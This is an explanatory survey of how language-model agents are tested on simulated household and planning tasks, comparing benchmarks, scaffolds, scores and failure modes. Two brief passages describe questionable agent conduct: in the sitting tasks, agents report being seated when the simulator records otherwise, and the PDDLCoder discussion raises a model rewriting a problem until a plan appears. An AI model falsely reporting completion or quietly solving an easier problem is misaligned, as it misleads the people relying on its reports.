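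EB-ALFRED's longer list of skills brought a new difficulty, because a model can plan the right action but give the wrong number for it. The model has to answer with each action's number as well as its name, and some numbers refer to different objects in different rooms. The solved examples in the prompt include no rooms with duplicate objects, so the model has to learn how the numbering works from a short explanation. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle both images and text, lists the shifting numbers and action lists among EmbodiedBench's weaknesses, along with quirks inherited from the simulators.

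An overall score doesn't show why an attempt failed. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of how researchers build such tests, lists simulator faults, poor planning, poor vision and misread language as possible causes of a single failure. Partial credit helps a little, since it distinguishes an agent that heated the apple but put it in the wrong place from one that did nothing. To find the cause, someone usually has to read the record of the attempt.

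### Small samples

Several of these tests are also small, especially when researchers split the results by task type. A dash in this table means the test leaves out that task type.

| Task type | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | LoTa-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 35 | 24 | 49 |
| Stack & Place | – | – | 33 |
| Pick Two & Place | 24 | 17 | – |
| Clean & Place | 27 | 31 | 35 |
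| Heat & Place | 16 | 23 | 34 |
| Cool & Place | 25 | 21 | 39 |
| Examine in Light | 13 | 18 | 15 |

(The LoTa-Bench numbers add up to 205, three fewer than the 208 tasks that Choi and colleagues say they used.)

With 13 tasks, each task accounts for almost eight percentage points of the score. EB-ALFRED's sets have 50 tasks each, so a model that scores 60% on one set could plausibly have a true success rate from about 46% to 74%. If the seven task types were equally common in a set, there would be only about seven tasks of each type, and each task would change the score for its type by about 14 points. For the full 300 tasks, the margin is about six points either way. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than these margins suggest because the models face the same tasks, but a ten-point gap on one set could still easily be due to chance.

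## How well do language models carry out household tasks, and where do they fail?

In an October 2026 comparison of ten models, the best two each completed about three-quarters of 40 household tasks, working from images of simulated rooms. The other eight each completed less than a third. In some failed attempts, the model left an object in almost the right place, never found what it was searching for, or wrote code that didn't run.

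### From 4% in 2020 to about 60% in 2025

Shridhar and colleagues trained the first ALFRED agent on the benchmark's demonstrations. It completed 4% of the test tasks in familiar rooms and 0.4% in unfamiliar ones. People who tried 100 of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms, using a keyboard and mouse, completed 91%.

That agent learned to choose actions directly from images and words. Later systems divided the work among separate parts. One part of FILM, from 2021, turned the instruction into a list of steps, and another built a map of the room from the camera images. FILM completed about a quarter of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms. Prompter, from 2022, had a similar design but used a language model to predict which furniture an object was likely to be near, and it completed just over 40%.

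At about the same time, general language models began to do ALFWorld's text tasks without training on them. Yao and colleagues' ReAct agent completed 71% of the tasks in its best run, while the best trained agent completed 37%. ReAct's score is hard to compare with Prompter's, because Prompter had to recognise objects in images and move around them.

In early 2025, Yang and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 64.0% of EB-ALFRED's 300 tasks, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 62.3% and GPT-4o 56.3%. The first two differ by only five tasks. Smaller models did much worse. The 90-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 completed 32.0%, and GPT-4o mini completed 24.0% and none of the 50 long tasks.

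By 2026, researchers were also training small models on ALFRED's training tasks and testing them on EB-ALFRED. *RoboAgent*, which describes one of these models, notes that all of EB-ALFRED's tasks take place in rooms from the training set. These models have therefore practised in the rooms where they are tested, so their scores are hard to compare with those of general models.

### Ten models on the same 40 tasks

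The best current evidence comes from the Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of 1,000 cases from 32 existing tests and one new one. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare ten models. (A VLM, or vision-language model, is a language model that also accepts images.) The Arena includes 20 tasks from ALFRED and 20 from ALFWorld. Both sets use images, so these ALFWorld tasks are not the text game that ReAct played, and two of them involve movable containers, a task type that the text game leaves out.

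The models act by writing short Python programs, which can call functions for looking around, searching, moving, handling objects and storing notes. After each program runs, the model sees the result, including any new images, and writes the next one. One program and its result make up a round, and a round can contain several actions. For each household task, a model has at most eight rounds, 120 steps in the simulator, 20 minutes and 320,000 tokens. It gets one attempt, and an attempt cut short by a program or connection error counts as a failure.

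| Model | Company | ALFRED (of 20) | ALFWorld with images (of 20) | Total (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 15 | 14 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 5 |
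| Qwen 3.5 397B | Alibaba | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Alibaba | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the paper's main text, open-weight models completed between 4 and 8 of the 40 tasks, but the detailed results add up to 5, 4 and 4.

GPT-6 Sol completed 15% of the ALFRED tasks in the Arena, while the much older GPT-4o completed 56% of the tasks in EB-ALFRED. These scores don't show that OpenAI's models have become worse at household tasks, because the tests differ. EB-ALFRED has a "find" command that does most of the searching, while in the Arena the model has to write working code and finish within eight rounds.

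The gap between the top two models and the rest is more informative because all ten had the same tasks and budget. On half of the 40 tasks, only one or two models succeeded. There were only four tasks that no model completed.

Huang and colleagues report higher main planning scores, 80.3% for Astra and 70.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, but 94 of the 157 tasks use text or symbols instead of images.

### Which chores are hard

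Huang and colleagues also give results for each type of task. The following table adds up the results from the two sets of 20 tasks and shows the top two models separately from the other eight.

| Task type | Tasks | Astra and Gemini 4 Argon: attempts completed | Other eight models: attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 8 | 15 of 16 (94%) | 14 of 64 (22%) |
| Stack & Place | 4 | 7 of 8 (88%) | 9 of 32 (28%) |
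| Examine in Light | 5 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Clean & Place | 6 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |
| Heat & Place | 4 | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1 of 32 (3%) |
| Pick Two & Place | 8 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 64 (6%) |
| Cool & Place | 5 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 40 (8%) |

The other eight models succeeded only once in 32 attempts at heating tasks such as "put a heated apple in the fridge", and that success came from Claude Opus 5.5. Heating and cooling require a model to operate an appliance and then take the object out again. Tasks with two objects require it to keep track of which one it has already moved. Either requirement could explain the low scores, since each adds steps that can go wrong.

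The number of steps can't fully explain the failures, though. Pick & Place has the simplest plan, since the agent only has to find an object, pick it up and put it somewhere, but the eight models still failed 78% of these attempts. Opus failed all four of ALFRED's Pick & Place tasks but completed one cleaning task, one cooling task and one that involved moving a container. A model that fails the simplest task but completes a longer one probably has trouble finding the object, using the functions or naming the destination, rather than working out the order of the steps.

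### How far to trust 40 attempts

With 40 tasks, Gemini 4 Argon's 75% is compatible with a true success rate from about 60% to 86%, and Fable's 33% with one from about 20% to 48%. These ranges don't overlap, so the top two models are almost certainly better than the rest under these conditions. Gemini 4 Argon and Astra differ by only one task, as do Fable and Opus, and that is too small a difference to show which model in each pair is better.

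The scores on each set of 20 tasks are even weaker evidence. Opus completed nine ALFWorld tasks and three ALFRED tasks, but if its ability were the same on both, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in twelve.

Each model also made only one attempt at each task, so nobody knows how often a model that failed would have succeeded on a second try. In another part of the Arena, nine of the models answered the same 220 questions about spatial relations five times, and Fable answered them three times. Their scores typically varied by one to five points between runs. Scores on 40 tasks with many steps would probably vary more.

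The settings also differed between models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran partly through a command-line program, where Huang and colleagues set the reasoning effort to its maximum for Sol and to high for Astra and Fable. They left it unset for models they reached through the companies' programming interfaces. They also limited replies to 1,800 tokens in the basic setup, and models that tend to reason at length before acting might do better with more room. The results are therefore best read as a comparison under a tight token limit, and don't establish the most each model could do.

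### Almost the right place

In one ALFRED task, the agent had to wash a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub. DeepSeek's model cleaned the soap and put it in an object called "Bathtub". The simulator accepted the action, but the attempt met only one of three goal conditions. The simulator has a separate object called "BathtubBasin" for the inside of the tub, and the goal required the soap to be there. If the task followed ALFRED's usual pattern, the one condition met was that the soap was clean.

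Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then inspected the bathtub, picked up the soap and put it in the basin. The last two actions raised its score from one condition to three. Qwen 3.8 Max also inspected the bathtub, washed the soap again and changed the destination. Gemini 4 Argon met all three conditions in six rounds, while DeepSeek's model used all eight without correcting the error.

DeepSeek's model did the right things in the right order, so it's hard to call this a planning failure in the Blocksworld sense. A person who saw the soap in the tub would probably have considered the job done, since the distinction between a bathtub and its basin rarely matters outside the simulator's scoring. But the agents' feedback included information about their progress, so the model could probably tell that something was still missing. The two models that recovered used the feedback to question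 the destination, which is a useful skill regardless of how the simulator names things.

This also makes the goal-condition score a little misleading. With only one of three goal conditions met, the agent appears to have barely started, but it would have succeeded if it had gotten one object name right.

### Running out of budget and stopping too soon

Astra failed 11 of the 40 household tasks, and in all 11 it used up its budget. It would probably have completed some of them with a larger budget, but perhaps not all. One of the four tasks that no model completed was to clean a spoon and put it away. Gemini 4 Argon met one of the three conditions by step 16 and made no further progress in the remaining 104 steps. DeepSeek's model also ended with one condition met after 120 steps. Another 100 steps might not have helped either of them.

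Models can also run out of rounds with many steps left. The clearest example comes from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, which the Arena also includes. The agent had to find an animal and carry it to a workshop. DeepSeek's model spent three of its eight rounds inspecting its surroundings without acting, and searched for the literal word "animal". It reached the greenhouse only in its last round of exploration and ended with 89 of its 100 steps unused. Opus correctly treated a blue jay's egg as an animal and completed the task in 14 steps, after using the simulator's feedback to correct an invalid command. It used less than half as many tokens as DeepSeek's model.

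Neither model wrote faulty code in that task, but faulty code also uses up rounds. Across all 157 planning tasks, Astra's code failed in only one attempt and Opus's in 105. Opus still completed the task in 48 of those attempts, though each failed program used one of its eight rounds. Huang and colleagues don't give separate figures for the household tasks, but failed programs may help explain why Opus did so much worse on them than Astra. If so, part of Opus's low score comes from a poor fit with the Arena's functions.

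A model can also stop too early because it wrongly treats the task as complete. The documented cases come from another set of Arena tasks, where the agent controls a simulated body and has to sit on a seat. Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek's model each issued the command to sit on the same couch, reported that they were seated and stopped, but the simulator recorded neither as sitting. The same mistake is possible in ALFRED, but it did not cause any of Astra's household failures.

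### Testing the parts of planning one at a time

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested four skills separately to locate errors that an overall score doesn't show. It removed vision by describing the objects and their states in words, and gave the model correct information for everything except the skill being tested. The tests used two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, but not ALFRED. Solutions averaged about 9 steps in VirtualHome and 15 in BEHAVIOR.

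The first skill is *goal interpretation*, which means turning an English instruction into a list of facts that must be true at the end. Li and colleagues compared the model's list with the correct one and gave the model's list an F1 score, which falls if the model leaves out required facts or adds unnecessary ones.

The second is *subgoal decomposition*, or listing the situations to pass through on the way to the goal. For "clean the fridge", the model might list that the cloth is wet, that the agent is holding it, that the agent is next to the fridge, and that the fridge is clean. A search program then looked for actions leading from each situation to the next, and the plan counted as successful if these actions reached the goal.

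The third, *action sequencing*, is ordinary planning. The model wrote the actions, and the simulator carried them out.

The fourth is *transition modeling*, in which the model writes the preconditions and effects of each action in PDDL. Li and colleagues compared these rules with ones written by experts. They also gave the model's rules to a classical planner to see whether it could find a plan. The table gives the results, in percent, for three of the 18 models.

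| Skill and measure | GPT-4o: VirtualHome | GPT-4o: BEHAVIOR | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: VirtualHome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: BEHAVIOR | o1-preview: VirtualHome | o1-preview: BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation (F1) | 36.5 | 79.2 | 33.0 | 82.7 | 42.7 | 81.6 |
| Subgoal decomposition (success) | 87.6 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 39.0 | 89.4 | 60.0 |
| Action sequencing (success) | 71.5 | 47.0 | 76.1 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 81.0 |
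| Transition modeling (F1) | 46.7 | 60.9 | 48.9 | 67.9 | 48.0 | 69.5 |
| Transition modeling (planner finds a plan) | 68.2 | 67.0 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 72.4 | 89.0 |

In BEHAVIOR, the most common failure in action sequencing was leaving out a necessary step, which caused 36% of GPT-4o's plans to fail, 25% of Claude's and 6% of o1-preview's. For example, a model might try to take something out of a closed box without opening it, or have a seated character act without standing up first. Putting steps in the wrong order was less common, at 9%, 5% and 0% respectively. The models almost never named objects or actions that didn't exist.

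o1-preview, the only reasoning model of the three, had largely stopped leaving out steps in BEHAVIOR. It did worse than the other two in VirtualHome, but mostly for different reasons. About 7% of its plans there were unreadable to the checking program, and another 12% named objects or actions that the simulator lacked.

Breaking a task into subgoals did not make it easier. In BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o did about equally well at subgoals and full action sequences, and the other two models did worse at subgoals. A list of subgoals still has to include every necessary situation, and models left some out here too.

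Models score low on goal interpretation in VirtualHome mostly because they add facts the goal doesn't require. GPT-4o found 59% of the required facts, but only 26% of the facts it listed were correct. For the task of drinking, it listed an open freezer as a final goal, although opening the freezer is only an intermediate step. A planner that followed this list exactly would have to leave the freezer open.

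Some other goal errors are debatable. For "serve a meal", every model put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate. Li and colleagues attribute this to everyday speech, in which people say "put the chicken on the table" without mentioning the plate. Counting this as an error seems fair, because a sensible cook would use a plate. But for "cleaning sneakers", they also marked models wrong for not requiring the shoes to be on the floor. Few people would guess this from the instruction, so the error seems to come more from an unstated requirement than from a failure to understand the task.

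These models are now two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current ones perform. The method is still useful because it shows that models make many errors even when the task requires no vision. The sharp fall in missing steps from GPT-4o to o1-preview is consistent with the soap task, where a newer model got every step right but failed because of the destination.

### Faults of seeing and faults of planning

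The most direct way to separate the two is to run the same tasks with and without images. Yang and colleagues did this for EB-ALFRED. Without images, GPT-4o did slightly better, and GPT-4o mini's score rose from 24.0% to 31.3%, a gain of 22 tasks out of 300. Even on the set of tasks whose instructions mention colour or shape, GPT-4o completed 52% without images and 46% with them. That difference is only three tasks, but one would expect images to help a great deal there.

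EB-ALFRED's failures are therefore mostly not faults of seeing. For the weaker model, images seem to have been a distraction.

The same study has a second household test, EB-Habitat, in which the agent can go only to furniture and must look for objects there. Images made little difference to GPT-4o's average score, which was 59.0% with them and 56.0% without. But on the 50 long tasks, its success rate fell from 64% to 36% when the images were removed. This suggests that images matter more when a task requires a lot of searching, although the long tasks are only one of six sets, and images didn't clearly help on the other five. The drop on long tasks agrees with the large benefit of images in AsgardBench.

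Huang and colleagues ran their 40 household tasks only with images, so the Arena allows just a rougher comparison between different tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 59 of the 73 text-based ScienceWorld tasks, while Gemini 4 Argon completed 52. On the household tasks with images, Fable completed 13 and Gemini 30. Fable can evidently plan and carry out long procedures when its surroundings are described in text, so its trouble with household tasks probably lies in using images to find things and act on them.

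Qwen 3.8 Max completed only 5 of the 40 household tasks, while Astra completed 29. Yet Qwen answered 68.9% of the Arena's questions about spatial relations in images correctly, compared with Astra's 69.4%, and completed 19 of 21 text-based chores in VirtualHome, one fewer than Astra. Trouble interpreting images or planning simple chores therefore wouldn't explain the gap. The VirtualHome chores are short, and seven of them only involve switching something on. On ScienceWorld's longer procedures, Qwen completed 29 tasks to Astra's 64. It may have trouble carrying out long tasks, which require a model to act, check what changed and choose the next action accordingly.

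The three open-weight models also did badly on text, completing 15%, 19% and 38% of the ScienceWorld tasks. Better vision alone would therefore probably not bring them close to Astra or Gemini 4 Argon on the household tasks. Repeating the 40 household tasks with written descriptions instead of images would show more clearly how much vision limits each of the ten models.

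## How much of a score is owed to the model and how much to the software around it?

In the Embodied Agent Arena, all ten models used the same functions and had the same budget. Most published scores are less comparable, because researchers usually connect a model to the test through a *scaffold*, meaning its prompts, memory, tools, checks and list of permitted actions. The scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on the 134 ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms. It completed 61% of them with ReAct and 97% with their own scaffold.

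### What common scaffolds add

Suppose the task is again to put a heated apple in the fridge. With ReAct, the prompt contains two solved examples and then the new task. The model writes either a thought or a command. After a thought, such as a guess that apples are usually on countertops, the game returns "OK" and nothing in the room changes. After a command, such as "go to countertop 1", it lists what is there. The software adds all this to the prompt, which keeps growing, and calls the model again until the task is complete or the steps run out. In Li and colleagues' tests, the model read about 57,000 tokens at each step with ReAct and about 12,000 with their own scaffold.

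*Reflexion* adds a step after a failure. If the task was to put a heated apple in the fridge and the agent put in a cold one, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a lesson, such as "heat the apple first". The software includes the lesson in the prompt for the next attempt. This can help, but a model that succeeds on its third try has had an easier test than one that had a single try.

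A *critic* is a second call to a language model, often the same one, that reads the proposed command before it runs and can reject it with a reason.

In *Tree of Thoughts*, the software searches over partial plans. It prompts the model for several ways to continue, has it score each one, keeps the best few and repeats. The scoring is the weak point, because half-finished plans are hard to judge. Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues note in *SPIRAL* that tree search often works poorly when rewards are sparse, as they are when only a completed task earns a reward.

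*Memory* can be a log of recent steps, a database of what has changed in the room, or a list of lessons from earlier tasks. Some scaffolds combine memory with search. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2026), the model extracts facts from each finished attempt, and a filter checks whether they help predict what happens next. The model then uses the facts to predict the results of possible actions a few steps ahead.

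These scaffolds all rely on the language model's own judgment. Others have a conventional program do the checking or planning, which makes it even harder to credit the score to the model.

### How far one model's score can move

Li and colleagues' scaffold, GiG, mostly keeps track of what the agent has seen. A program turns each written observation into a graph of objects and the relations between them, such as "cup 1 is on table 1", and updates it as the agent explores. The model reads this summary instead of the whole history. A small neural network converts each graph into a list of numbers, which the software uses to recognise when the agent has returned to an earlier situation and warn the model that it is in a loop.

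GiG can also show the model the result of each possible next action and retrieve useful steps from past successes. Li and colleagues left out both features for ALFWorld, where the agent can't know in advance what it will find and objects are placed at random. So GiG's lead there comes mainly from an organized record of the room and a warning about loops. The table shows the share of tasks that three models completed.

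| Scaffold | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 61% | – | – |
| ReCAP (splits the task into a tree of subtasks) | 89% | 82% | 86% |
| ExpeL (applies written insights from past attempts) | 91% | 75% | 89% |
| GiG | 97% | 97% | 91% |

With ReAct, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini got no score because they wrote badly formed commands or repeated the same actions. The gap between models also depends on the scaffold. Qwen beat DeepSeek-R1 by 16 points with ExpeL but tied with it with GiG, so neither result alone shows which model is better at household tasks.

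Li and colleagues also tested GiG's parts separately, apparently on Robotouille, a simulated kitchen. Qwen completed 74% of the tasks with ReAct, 80% with GiG's lookahead alone and 90% with its loop warnings alone. In many of ReAct's failures, the model was probably repeating itself, which a simple program can detect.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, compared scaffolds more systematically. They split an agent into perception, memory, reasoning, reflection and action, with fixed connections between the parts, so they could replace one part without changing the others. Their ALFRED test has only seven tasks, one of each type, including putting a heated apple in the fridge. GPT-5 mini completed the apple task with only one scaffold, which combined ReAct with a database of past steps.

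Qwen3.5-27B's success rate ranged from 0% with no added reasoning to 70% with the best of 34 scaffolds, but chance could account for much of that range. The scaffolds averaged about 27%. If each had that true success rate and made seven attempts, the best would still succeed on at least five about half the time.

Averages over several kinds of memory are more reliable. The table gives them for scaffolds without reflection.

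| How the model reasons | Kinds of memory | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6 | 43% | 35% |
| Chain of thought | 5 | 44% | 34% |
| Plan-and-Solve (writes a plan before acting) | 5 | 14% | 8% |
| Debate between several copies of the model | 5 | 12% | 18% |

Here, how the model reasoned made a bigger difference than its size. The agent did badly when it wrote a plan first, perhaps because it had seen little of the room when it wrote it.

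Chen and colleagues' results call for some caution. Some success rates are 20% or 50%, which are impossible with a single attempt at each of seven tasks, so the researchers must have averaged several runs or used other tasks. GPT-5 mini with ReAct and basic memory also completes one of seven tasks (about 14%) in one table but has a 40% success rate in another.

Their examples of failures are more convincing. The largest group of ALFRED failures, 44%, came from misreading what had already happened. In one, the agent had to put two pillows on the sofa. It put one there, mistook it for the second pillow, and kept picking it up and putting it back. In another, the agent had to cool some bread and put it on the countertop, but stopped once the bread was in the fridge. With a memory that recorded each change of state, the same model took the bread out and finished the task.

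### What ReAct's examples contribute

Yao and colleagues credited ReAct's success to alternating thoughts with actions. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested this by changing only the two solved examples in the prompt. In one version, they moved all the thoughts to the start of each example. In another, they replaced the thoughts with encouragement to work step by step that contained nothing about the task. They also replaced one or both examples with ones showing a different chore.

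| Model | Standard ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Empty thoughts | One example of another chore | Both examples of another chore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 6.6% |

The three OpenAI models did better when the thoughts came all at once, so the benefit did not come from alternating them with actions. Verma and colleagues also conclude that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. That fits the results for the OpenAI models, but Claude 3 Opus lost almost half its successes when the thoughts were empty.

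All four models did far worse when neither example matched the task. Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that the models copy from similar examples instead of reasoning. I think missing information explains some of the drop. The prompt they illustrate doesn't list the commands, so the model has to learn them from the examples. For heating tasks, both examples showed an object being put somewhere, and neither showed that the game accepts "heat apple 1 with microwave 1", so a person with the same prompt might also get stuck.

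Another of their tests avoids this problem. They showed GPT-3.5 Instruct how to put one object somewhere and asked it to do the same with two. Although both tasks use the same commands, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. GPT-3.5 Turbo also fell from 27.6% to 1.6% when the examples used synonyms, such as "refrigerator" for "fridge", although the other three models did much better with the synonyms. At least these older models, then, did depend on close examples.

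Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* after adding GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and a simulated online shop. Models that reason at much greater length may depend less on examples, which is another reason to compare models only when their prompts contain the same examples.

### Planning in advance and acting one step at a time

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., October 2026) shows whether acting step by step helps a model plan when nothing is hidden. ALFWorld can't show this because it hides most of the room. The researchers wrote 50 tasks, ten in each of five areas: Blocksworld, a robot carrying balls between rooms, package delivery, assigning internet traffic to servers, and placing hospital patients in beds. Two tasks in each area have no solution. The models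 read the tasks in English, while a PDDL description they couldn't see determined whether each action was possible.

The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in two ways. In 1,200 attempts, a model used one of six prompting methods to write a complete plan in advance or declare the task unsolvable. In the other 600, it acted through tools, using ReAct, a form of Reflexion or a critic. Some tools only looked up information, such as the rules or the current state, and others changed the state. An impossible action ended the attempt.

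Each model did worse when it acted than when it planned in advance. The table shows the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each one completed.

| Model | Plan in advance, direct answer | Plan in advance, best method | Acting with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

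GPT-4o had the best result both for planning in advance (78%, with chain of thought) and for acting (40%). The comparison is slightly unfair to acting, because the planning score is the best of six methods and the acting score is the best of three. When GPT-4o uses the plain method for each, a direct answer for planning and ReAct for acting, the gap is 17.5 points, or seven tasks.

Still, there should be no gap in that direction at all. An agent can look up the overview, the objects, the rules and the current state in four calls, which gives it everything a model planning in advance receives. It can then write the same plan, carry it out one action at a time and submit. If the shortest plan has $L$ steps, this takes $L + 5$ calls, and the agents were allowed

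$$K = \max(20,\, 3L).$$

A four-step Blocksworld problem, for example, takes 9 of the 20 allowed calls. The same argument applies to any plan that fits in the budget, as every successful plan the models wrote in advance did. Acting can therefore never be harder than planning in advance in this test, so the loss must come from how the agent works.

The agents failed mainly by trying impossible actions, which ended about two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks. The instructions warned that an impossible action would end the attempt and advised checking the state when unsure, but the agents checked it before only 7.3% of their actions. They never checked it in 58% of the attempts in which they took any action.

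Checking more often would have caught many mistakes, but the lack of checking can't explain why acting step by step went worse than planning in advance, because a model that plans in advance can't check anything either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan. That seems right to me, because the scaffold prompts the model for the next action, and the model can produce a plausible one without working out what it will lead to.

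Neither addition to ReAct improved the score. The critic had only the same history as the agent and could not check the state, so it let through nearly all the same mistakes. Its rejections also used up calls, and 15% of attempts at solvable tasks ran out of budget, compared with 0.6% for ReAct. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct answer and did worse for three of the four models. Success at planning in advance ranged from 17% to 61% between models, averaged over methods, and from 28% to 48% between methods, averaged over models. The model mattered more than the prompt here, the opposite of what happened on ALFWorld.

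The models seem to assume that every task has a solution. In 360 attempts at impossible tasks, they recognised that the task was impossible only 32 times (8.9%). These tasks included a tower of blocks that would have to loop back on itself and a delivery to a city that had lost its only truck. When the models planned in advance, more than half of their successes at recognising impossible tasks came from one task, in which a robot could never free a gripper to pick up a ball. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

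Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose models without built-in long reasoning, because scaffolds like ReAct and Tree of Thoughts were designed for such models. That makes the study a fair test of the scaffolds, but it limits what the percentages show about AI in late 2026. Reasoning models are much better at planning, and they might well plan before acting unprompted. The argument that acting need not be harder holds for any model, so repeating the test with a current one would show whether the gap has closed. Models may be slower to improve at recognising impossible tasks, since even o1-preview missed most of the impossible Blocksworld problems.

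The study is also small. Each combination ran once on 40 solvable tasks, and none of the differences between prompting methods were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The results may not carry over to household tasks, where an agent has to explore before it can plan.

### Letting other software check the plan or make it

In *LLM-Modulo*, an approach Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model writes a plan and one or more outside checkers, such as VAL, examine it. If the task is to put the orange block on the red one, the model might start with "pick up orange". The checker reports that the yellow block is on top of the orange one, and the software passes this to the model, which tries again. The loop ends when a plan passes every check or the attempts run out.

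Every plan that comes out of this loop is valid, however bad the model is at planning. The score shows only how often the loop produces a plan in time. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of success within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

GPT-4 solves about 35% of ordinary Blocksworld problems in one attempt ($p = 0.35$). If attempts were independent, five checked attempts would raise its score to 88% with no improvement in its planning. The real gain would be smaller because a model that fails a hard problem once is likely to fail it again, though the checker's explanations should help. Even so, a score after five checked attempts does not measure the same thing as a score after one.

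*LLM+P*, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the model even less of the planning to do. A person supplies the general rules of the task, and the model translates the starting state and goal from English into PDDL. A classical planner then finds the plan, and the model translates it back into English. *One STEP at a time* (2024) mentions a similar system, LLM-DP.

A high LLM+P score mostly shows that the model translates problems into PDDL well. If the model writes "red on orange" where the goal was "orange on red", the planner will return a valid plan for the wrong problem, and a validator that uses the model's PDDL will accept it. The validator needs a separate, correct copy of the problem to catch the error.

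Later systems have the model do more of the translation. Saraiva and Kirste found that earlier attempts to write a full formal description in one go were brittle, so they had the model build it piece by piece through tool calls. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), the model repairs its PDDL files when the planner finds no solution. This makes sense if the usual cause is a translation mistake, but if the task is impossible, a model that keeps changing the description until a plan appears may end up solving an easier problem than the one it was given.

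*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) uses *answer-set programming* instead of PDDL. The model writes facts and rules, and a program called a solver looks for solutions that satisfy them all. In one example, b2 is on b0, b1 is on the table, and the goal is a tower with b0 at the bottom, b1 in the middle and b2 on top. The solver looks for a plan of length one, then two, and so on, and stops at the first length that works. If each step moves a block straight to its new place, the shortest plan has three steps: b2 to the table, b1 onto b0, and b2 onto b1. The solver guarantees that no shorter plan exists, provided the model wrote the rules correctly.

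Disguised problems such as Mystery Blocksworld should be much easier for a model paired with a solver than for the model alone. Like a classical planner, a solver ignores what the names mean, so the misleading words can cause errors only while the model is writing the description for the solver. Success on Mystery Blocksworld with a solver is therefore weak evidence that the model has become better at planning with unfamiliar words.

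Other tools leave the search to the model. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, let Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, call a PDDL simulator while it worked on 102 competition problems. A simulator tracks where every block is, which models often get wrong, but the model still has to choose the moves. A score with a simulator is therefore better evidence of a model's planning than a score with a planner, but weaker evidence than a score with no tools.

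### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Scores in household tests depend heavily on whether the agent is given a list of permitted actions. GiG's prompt lists the actions possible at that moment, while a ReAct prompt like the one Verma and colleagues illustrate relies on examples to teach the commands. If one agent gets the list and another doesn't, part of any difference between their scores comes from the list. A list also prevents many of the errors that ended the agents' attempts in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests.

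A list of visible objects has a similar effect on tests that use images. Chen and colleagues gave their ALFRED agents camera images and a list of every visible object within 1.5 metres. An agent with that list doesn't have to recognise an apple in the picture, so its score can't be compared with the score of an agent that does.

The budget includes the number of steps, the tokens allowed per call, the number of attempts, and the cost of any second model that acts as a critic. Li and colleagues limited every call to 4,096 tokens, including the model's reasoning. This may have hurt DeepSeek-R1 more than Qwen3-235B, because only DeepSeek-R1 tends to reason at length.

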